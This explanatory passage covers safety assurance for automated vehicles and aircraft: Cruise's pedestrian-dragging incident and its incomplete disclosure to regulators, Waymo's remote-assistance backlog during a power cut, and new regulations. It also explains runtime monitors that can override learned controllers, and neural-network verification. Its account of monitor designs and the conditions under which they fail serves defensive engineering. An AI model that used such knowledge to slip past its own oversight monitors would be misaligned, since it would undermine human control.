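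Unlike a criminal charge against one person, a civil case can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injured her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to him and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. It argued that the driver was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's braking, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Californian juries had cleared the company in two Autopilot trials in 2023.

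## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A driverless taxi cannot rely on a person behind the wheel to watch the road and brake, the arrangement that failed in Tempe. Instead, the company limits where and when the car may drive, designs it to stop by itself when it cannot continue, and employs remote staff to respond to its requests for guidance. In San Francisco, a Cruise car did serious harm during one of these automatic stops, and two years later Waymo's remote staff could not keep up when a power cut triggered many requests for help at once.

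### Operating limits and the planned stop

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes time of day, roads and weather in the operational design domain. For example, a company might declare that its taxis can drive in one mapped part of a city, on streets with limits up to 45 mph, at any hour, but not in snow. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify that it has designed the cars so that they cannot drive themselves anywhere else.

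The limits on area and speed are easier to enforce than those on weather. Ordinary code can compare the car's position with a boundary on a map, block routes that cross it and cap the speed. For weather, the software has to infer from its sensors that rain has become too heavy, and it can be wrong, so the limit depends partly on the system's own judgement. The company can reduce this dependence by having staff withdraw the whole fleet when the forecast is bad.

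If a car reaches a limit or a part fails during a trip, the car performs a *fallback* that ends in a *minimal risk condition*. California defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in its lane or pull over to the kerb. Stopping in the lane requires little sensing, but the car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Pulling over clears the road, but the car has to keep driving, perhaps with the fault that made it end the trip.

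### Remote assistance and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice, but the car still drives itself. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance in real time. A delay of a few seconds is tolerable in remote assistance if the car can operate safely while it waits, but it could be fatal in remote driving.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its staff can advise a truck but cannot control it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

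Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Its reply, which the senator published with Interiano's, gives more detail. Waymo had over 3,000 cars in six US cities and about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. No agent watches a particular car. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request, and a free agent with the right certification answers. The median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. On average, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's review. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

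*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene, which would help show how much the cars depend on people. Waymo considers these figures trade secrets and argues that the number of requests is not material to how well its cars drive. The second point is partly fair, since a cautious car may request help in situations it would have handled correctly. But without the number of requests and the time each one takes, an outsider cannot work out whether 70 people are enough.

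The senator's office also criticises the transmission delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. It cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second in transmission matters little when a person needs several seconds to understand a scene.

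Wrong answers are a more serious problem. The companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice, and a car can do this when its own sensors show the danger. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But if a car asks a question because it cannot interpret what it sees, it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

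Some companies also allow staff to move a car. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its operators can take control of a car travelling at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

### Cruise: a planned stop that injured a pedestrian

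On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

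Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car, so it began to pull over. The software had also lost track of the woman, although one of the car's cameras still showed her legs. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

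Pulling over is a sensible safe state after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It did harm here because the software decided whether to stay or move using the same perception that had just failed. Remote staff could hardly have helped, since the car covered the 20 feet in a few seconds, too fast for a person to open the video and understand it. A rule that the car must stay still after any possible contact with a person would require much less information. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

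According to Waymo's letter, its cars are also designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how the car makes sure no one is underneath it before it moves.

### How Cruise undermined verification

The taxi had recorded the whole event, but regulators relied on Cruise to show it to them. The next day, Cruise employees met officials and played a video over an unreliable internet connection. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the employees had intended to show the complete sequence, but that they relied on the video to show the dragging and never mentioned it. The DMV said that it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted the dragging.

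On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to settle with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

An outsider could have used the car's records to check what happened, but the company decided which part to present and what to say about it. For serious incidents, a regulator needs to receive the complete recording directly, with a written timeline to compare with the data.

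### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars could handle dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

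Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The fleet could fail even if each car behaved as designed, because no single car's operating limits covered the number of cars needing help. However, the software did determine how often the cars requested help.

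The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move. This is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

The stoppages could be dangerous without causing a crash. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. At a city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for police and fire crews. City officials and the company agreed that removing disabled cars depended too heavily on emergency crews.

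### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of staff who are busy at any moment is

B = N × r × h,

where *N* is the number of cars, *r* is the number of requests per car per hour, and *h* is the time needed to handle a request, in hours. If 1,000 cars each send one 30-second request an hour, about eight people are busy (1,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 = 8.3). At 20 requests an hour, the figure rises to 167. A widespread fault can also make each request take longer, because the agent has to deal with a blocked street instead of a simple question:

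| Requests per car per hour | Staff busy at 30 seconds each | Staff busy at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 |
| 5 | 42 | 167 |
| 20 | 167 | 667 |

Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 cars would keep 20 to 40 people busy. If every Waymo agent could answer every kind of question, the company's 70 agents could handle 8,400 half-minute requests an hour. That would be 2.8 requests an hour for each of its 3,000 cars if all of them were on the road.

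A company needs more staff than the average workload would require, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send an average of one request per hour, at random and independently of one another, and that handling times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds. Under the standard Erlang C queueing formula, about 76 per cent of requests have to wait with nine people on duty, 18 per cent with 12 people, and only 3 per cent with 15. Fifteen people would look like plenty, both from this calculation and from months of ordinary records.

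A power cut makes the requests depend on one another. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars now needs help after every three minutes of driving and cannot continue without an answer. Fifteen people can answer 1,800 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 33 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and waits for about 30, so only about 90 cars are moving at any moment.

A long queue can form even when the total amount of work is modest. If each of the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco had prompted a 30-second request, answering them all would have taken 58 hours of staff time, or 50 minutes for 70 people. The requests were probably bunched together, and cars that were already stuck probably took much longer to sort out. Average response times from normal days would not have shown either problem. Human help is least available when many cars need it for the same reason, so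 a company has to test its staffing against a shared fault, such as a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update.

### What changed after the power cut

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests to remote staff rather than keep many more people on call, most of whom would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025), an update helps the cars recognise a large power cut, act more decisively and pull over without overwhelming the remote staff.

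This lowers *r* by transferring decisions from people to software. Whether it is safe depends on how often the confirmation check had been preventing mistakes. Markey had asked how often remote sessions changed a car's plan, but Waymo withheld that figure and the number of requests.

Another remedy is to limit the number of cars according to the number of free staff. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. An inspector could test this fleet-wide operating limit by simulating a surge in requests and checking whether the system stops accepting trips. The limit would not remove cars already on the road, so they also need to be able to clear a junction without help.

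Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed the need to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has since asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

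California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Several address what went wrong in the power cut, although the DMV had published its proposal before then, in April 2025 (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an area closed to driverless cars, the company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave. The limit applies only to sending the instruction, which a stuck car may be unable to obey. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

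### What California requires as proof

To get a permit, a company must now submit a description of its *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover subjects including operating limits, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance, remote operations and incident response. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) counts 14 required areas and notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV therefore has wide discretion, although it may bring in outside experts.

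The DMV asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the safety case, but does not require them to submit all of it, because the full material may be long and highly technical. This makes review practical but lets the company choose what the regulator sees first. After Cruise, the DMV's power to demand more information is essential, and it will need to use that power before accidents as well as after them.

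Companies must also test on public roads, first with a safety driver and then without one. An ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles at each stage, or 100,000 in total. That is enough to expose frequent faults but provides little evidence about injury risk. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported injury crash per two million miles. A system with ten times that rate would still have about a 60 per cent chance of completing 100,000 miles without an injury crash.

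Under the adopted rules, every remote assistant must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. Assistants need a driving licence and training for each kind of request they handle, and remote drivers also need individual permits. The company must describe how it decides how many assistants should be available, and report the average and maximum transmission delays. A description of the staffing process is weaker proof than a test, so the rules could usefully add a drill in which many cars request help at the same moment and the longest wait is reported to the DMV.

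Once cars are in service, companies must report collisions, hard braking, system failures and immobilisations. The DMV dropped its requirement to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time a test car left automated mode, because many were precautionary and revealed little about safety. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and Covington says the company must respond within 72 hours. If problems emerge, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or the weather in which it operates, without shutting down the whole service.

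### The UN regulation and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force, but an official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to be in January 2027, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

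The regulation also relies on a safety case. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits, monitor the cars in service and store safety-relevant data. The drafts rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits driving, which involves too many possible situations to test one by one, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessors' skill and independence.

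The forum also prepared a parallel *global technical regulation*, which matters for the United States because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. Countries that support such a regulation still have to write it into their own law, so the vote did not by itself create new duties for American companies.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more concrete standard. The government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Act makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a service without a driver also needs a licensed operator. It makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if a death or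 serious injury follows. A company that concealed something like the dragging in San Francisco could be prosecuted for this. The government planned to allow commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

### Crash rates

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo. In its letter to Markey, the company reported that its cars, over 127 million driverless miles, had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Outsiders can check part of this, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA and Waymo does not ask the agency to keep its crash descriptions confidential. The result depends on how the researchers estimate human drivers' crash rate on similar streets.

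Insurance claims provide a partly independent check, since people outside the taxi company decide whether to file them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, so its analysis was less independent than its data source.

Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida, who had no such tie, compared crash records for automated and human-driven vehicles in a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*. Automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most situations, but about five times the odds at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. The study pooled different companies' systems and lacked data on the miles driven in each condition, so readers cannot use it to calculate a crash rate for Waymo or any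 other fleet.

These studies make it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers in the places where they operate. The studies cannot yet establish the cars' death rate, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 127 million miles. The cars also had remote staff available, so the figures do not show how safe they would be without help. Crash statistics also leave out harms such as the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco. Regulators can count such harms only if companies report when their cars block a road and for how long.

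## Aircraft: a checked monitor around a learned controller

An aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a driverless taxi can, so whatever takes over from a failing controller must be able to fly it. Engineers normally trace every behaviour of aircraft software back to a written requirement, but they cannot do this for a neural network because it learns its behaviour from training data. With *runtime assurance*, they leave the network unverified and instead verify a simpler system around it that can take control away.

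### How runtime assurance works

The main controller does the job as well as possible and may be a network that nobody fully understands. A backup controller does only what safety requires and is simple enough to verify. Many times a second, the main controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, and a runtime monitor uses the sensor readings to predict where that action would leave the aircraft. If the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise, it blocks the action and gives control to the backup while recovery is still possible.

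The monitor only has to predict whether the aircraft will be safe over the next short stretch, without judging whether an action is sensible. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) postulates that this prediction is far less complex than navigating a planned route. If this is true, engineers can verify the monitor and leave navigation to the network.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and called it the Simplex architecture. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. In Simplex, engineers first work out the set of states from which the simple controller can recover without breaking a safety limit. As long as the system stays inside that set, the complex controller may take any action, including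 ones its designers did not foresee.

The standards body ASTM International published the idea as a standard practice for drones, F3269, in 2017, and extended it to aircraft systems in general in a 2021 revision. The main controller can also be a human. For example, since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls it up.

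The backup is often the hardest component to design. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* tests its method on a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The parachute softens the landing, but the drone may still come down on a road. The paper assumes that a suitable backup exists and focuses on when to switch to it. It uses machine learning to make that decision, so the monitor would need to be verified before anyone could rely on it as the checked component.

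*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes drones that inspect underground mines and need a more elaborate backup. A mine has no satellite positioning, and a drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land by itself. A collision on the way could, in the worst case, start a fire or cause an explosion.

For early flights, engineers can add a human pilot as another safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A monitor tracks both aircraft and the network's commands, and intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Separate *safety trips* limit the flight to part of the aircraft's capabilities, and a pilot on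 board can take over at any time. The paper analyses hazards before the system is built, so it provides design requirements but no evidence that the system works.

### The switching rule for a taxiing aircraft

The simplest case is on the ground, where a stopped aircraft is safe. A learned controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup applies the brakes. Let *v* be the speed, *τ* the delay between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance to the obstacle.

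During the delay, the aircraft covers v × τ. Once the brakes act, its speed falls to zero in v/a seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The monitor must therefore switch when

d ≤ vτ + v²/(2a).

At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop, 5 for the delay and 25 for braking. At 20 m/s it needs 110 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

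The delay must include the time between checks. If the monitor runs once every 0.1 seconds, an aircraft at 10 m/s can be just outside the threshold at one check and a metre past it at the next. The formula also holds only if speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate the aircraft. At 1 m/s² for half a second, the aircraft would cover 5.1 metres and reach 10.5 m/s. It would then need 27.6 metres to stop, so the safe threshold would be 32.7 metres.

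If the estimates are wrong, the aircraft reaches the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2a(d − vτ)), where *d* is the true distance at which the monitor switched and the other values are also the true ones. The table shows several errors for an aircraft whose true speed is 10 m/s:

| What is wrong | True distance at the switch | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 m | 30 m | 0 |
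| The delay is 1 s | 30 m | 35 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Braking is only 1.5 m/s² | 30 m | 38.3 m | 5.0 m/s |
| Both of these | 30 m | 43.3 m | 6.3 m/s |
| The distance reading is 10% too long | 27.3 m | 30 m | 3.3 m/s |
| The speed reading is 10% too low | 24.8 m | 30 m | 4.6 m/s |
| The sensors miss the obstacle | No switch | 30 m | 10 m/s |

Small errors matter because braking removes much of the speed in the last few metres. An extra half-second of delay leaves the aircraft 5 metres short of its stopping distance, so it hits the obstacle at almost half its original speed.

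Engineers can protect against these errors by assuming the worst. If they allow for a delay of 1 second and braking of 1 m/s², as on a slippery surface, the threshold rises to 60 metres. But aircraft waiting for take-off queue much closer together, and crews may switch off a monitor that keeps braking unnecessarily. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their aims: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions.

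### What the switching rule proves

The safety proof assumes that the aircraft starts with enough room to stop. At each check, the learned controller may continue if the aircraft will still have enough room at the next check. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately and the aircraft stops in time. Because this holds at every check, the aircraft never hits the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof.

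The proof does depend on several other conditions. The sensors must detect the obstacle and must not overstate the distance or understate the speed by more than the margin allows. The brakes must achieve the assumed rate within the assumed delay. The obstacle must stay still, because a fuel truck driving towards the aircraft would close the distance faster. The monitor and backup must also run correctly even if the main controller crashes or overloads the computer all three share.

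The proof covers only collisions with that obstacle. The aircraft could still take the wrong taxiway or cross a runway without permission, and each of these hazards needs its own rule. Some hazards are hard to express as a few measurable quantities. This is especially difficult for language models that do office work, so the gates that banks build around these models usually check permissions rather than predict consequences.

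### Proofs about a learned collision-avoidance controller

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the network itself, instead of putting a monitor around it. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right.

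In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues set out to check these networks for every input within a given range instead of a sample. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, more than any computer could list. The Reluplex algorithm therefore leaves most units undecided and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it must.

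Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would advise a drone to carry on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved a second property for 41 of 45 networks, while the other four runs exceeded the time limit. A third property, that carrying on is never the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed in 35 of 36 networks. The algorithm produced an input that demonstrated each failure.

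The proof of the first property covers a small range of situations, with the other aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres) away. Both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second, much too soon for a turn to separate them. The property is a useful check that the network behaves consistently, but it does not show that the aircraft would avoid each other. The proof also assumes exact inputs, but a sensor that misplaces the other aircraft can give the network numbers outside the proven range.

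Each decision changes the next input, so whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole series of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this *closed loop* in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice at once and turns ideally, and another aircraft that flies straight. They still found starting positions from which the aircraft collided. The networks compressed an early prototype and were never used in service, but the result shows that a network can pass exact proofs about its individual outputs and still fail to prevent collisions.

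Cameras make such proofs harder still, because nobody can describe every image that shows a runway's centre line as exactly as engineers can express "another aircraft is 1,600 feet ahead" as a range of numbers. Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system in which a network tracks the centre line in camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) therefore searched for failures in this system instead of trying to prove there were none. They described runway scenes in a programming language, ran them in a flight simulator, sorted the failures into distinct kinds and confirmed the causes with further tests. Retraining the network using these findings eliminated several kinds of failure and improved its overall performance. But it could not show that no other failures remained, which is why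 a monitor is needed as well.

Recent work tries to combine proof before use with checks during use. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies *neural certificates* while the system runs. These are learned functions meant to show that a controller stays safe. Verifying them during operation avoids having to cover every possible state in advance, but a failed check in flight helps only if there is still time to recover.

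Farrell and colleagues report a fuller test on a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. The arm has to find a place to grip a drifting object, grip it and pull it closer without a collision. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for an existing system, proved some properties before running it, and used runtime monitors to check others. The monitors could detect faults the researchers introduced deliberately, but the summary gives no count of missed faults or false alarms, so it does not show how reliable the monitors were. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation proved problematic on physical hardware, which suggests that engineers should measure delays and braking rates on the real machine before putting them into a switching rule.

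Such combinations are still uncommon. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds that developers in all four fields have done little to integrate formal verification with runtime monitoring.

### How MCAS gained authority over the tail

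A component that can override others also needs limits. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It was conventional software with fixed rules, not AI. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor.

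The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher. They made it too easy for the pilot to pull the nose up further at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Low-speed manoeuvres do not produce high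 g-forces, so Boeing also removed the g-force condition.

The second change made the first more dangerous. Because MCAS now required only one condition instead of two, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate it by itself in ordinary flight. The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight and did not compare it with the other.

The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately, not to their total. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the electric switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor still showed a high angle, acted again. Two uncorrected activations could therefore move the stabiliser by 5 degrees.

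The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, criticised Boeing for giving information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups. This made it difficult for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to recognise what the changes meant as a whole.

### The assumed pilot response

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counteract it quickly. The assumed time was three seconds, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019).

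MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In three seconds it would move it 0.8 degrees, which a pilot could correct without much difficulty, and in a little over nine seconds it would move it the full 2.5 degrees. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

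The NTSB examined this assumption in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and can trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The tests therefore measured how quickly pilots respond to one clear problem. A crew in flight would face several at once, some with different checklists, making it harder to understand what was happening.

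### What failed in each accident

On the Lion Air flight, a repaired sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook from take-off, and the crew had to deal with conflicting speed and altitude readings. MCAS, which the crew's flight manual did not mention, activated more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

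The assumption that a crew would quickly recognise the problem failed in this accident. Of the steps in the time condition introduced earlier, understanding took too long. The crew noticed the effect and could act, since they kept countering it, but they did not identify its cause. The previous day, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible, but Boeing's analysis had assumed that any two pilots would manage it in seconds.

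After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond by cutting electric power to the stabiliser and turning it with a hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew knew about this instruction. Soon after take-off, their left sensor failed and MCAS pushed the nose down. They cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel. They later switched the power back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

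The Ethiopian accident contradicted a different assumption, that a crew who identified the fault could still undo its effect. The stop control disabled MCAS, but it also disabled the motor the pilots needed to bring the nose up. Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the accident. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 attributes it mainly to MCAS and its dependence on one sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power, which let the speed build up. Both views can be right, since a recovery procedure that works only below a certain speed needs to include a warning about that limit.

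Both accidents began because MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes address the faulty input, the missing limit on MCAS's total effect and the pilots' ability to counteract it. The same three points apply to any runtime monitor, because a monitor that acts on a false reading can make a safe flight dangerous.

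### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

MCAS shows how much depends on what authority the pilots keep. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses that question to classify systems based on AI. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 divides them into three levels, each with two sublevels:

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the pilot, controller or operator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
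| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicts how a situation will develop |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full; the person monitors everything and can override it | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and shares tasks as conditions change | Partial; the person can still intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot |
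| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Limited; the person steps in after an alert | One operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a flight if necessary |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | None, because no person takes part | Drone flights without an operator |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background and has no direct contact with users or link to decisions, as it explained to Asian and Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026).

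A system's level depends on the most it can do and does not change during a flight, even if the pilot switches some functions off. If the level is in doubt, EASA expects the developer to choose the higher one. Up to Level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. EASA says accountability at Level 3 will need separate thought, because the system then has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

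Level 2A can put a person either in the loop or on it, while Level 3A keeps the person on the loop but does not require them to watch continuously. Level 3A therefore avoids relying on constant attention, the weakness of Uber's arrangement in Tempe, but its safety depends on the alert coming early enough. An operator with 20 drones may also receive several alerts at once, as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco power cut.

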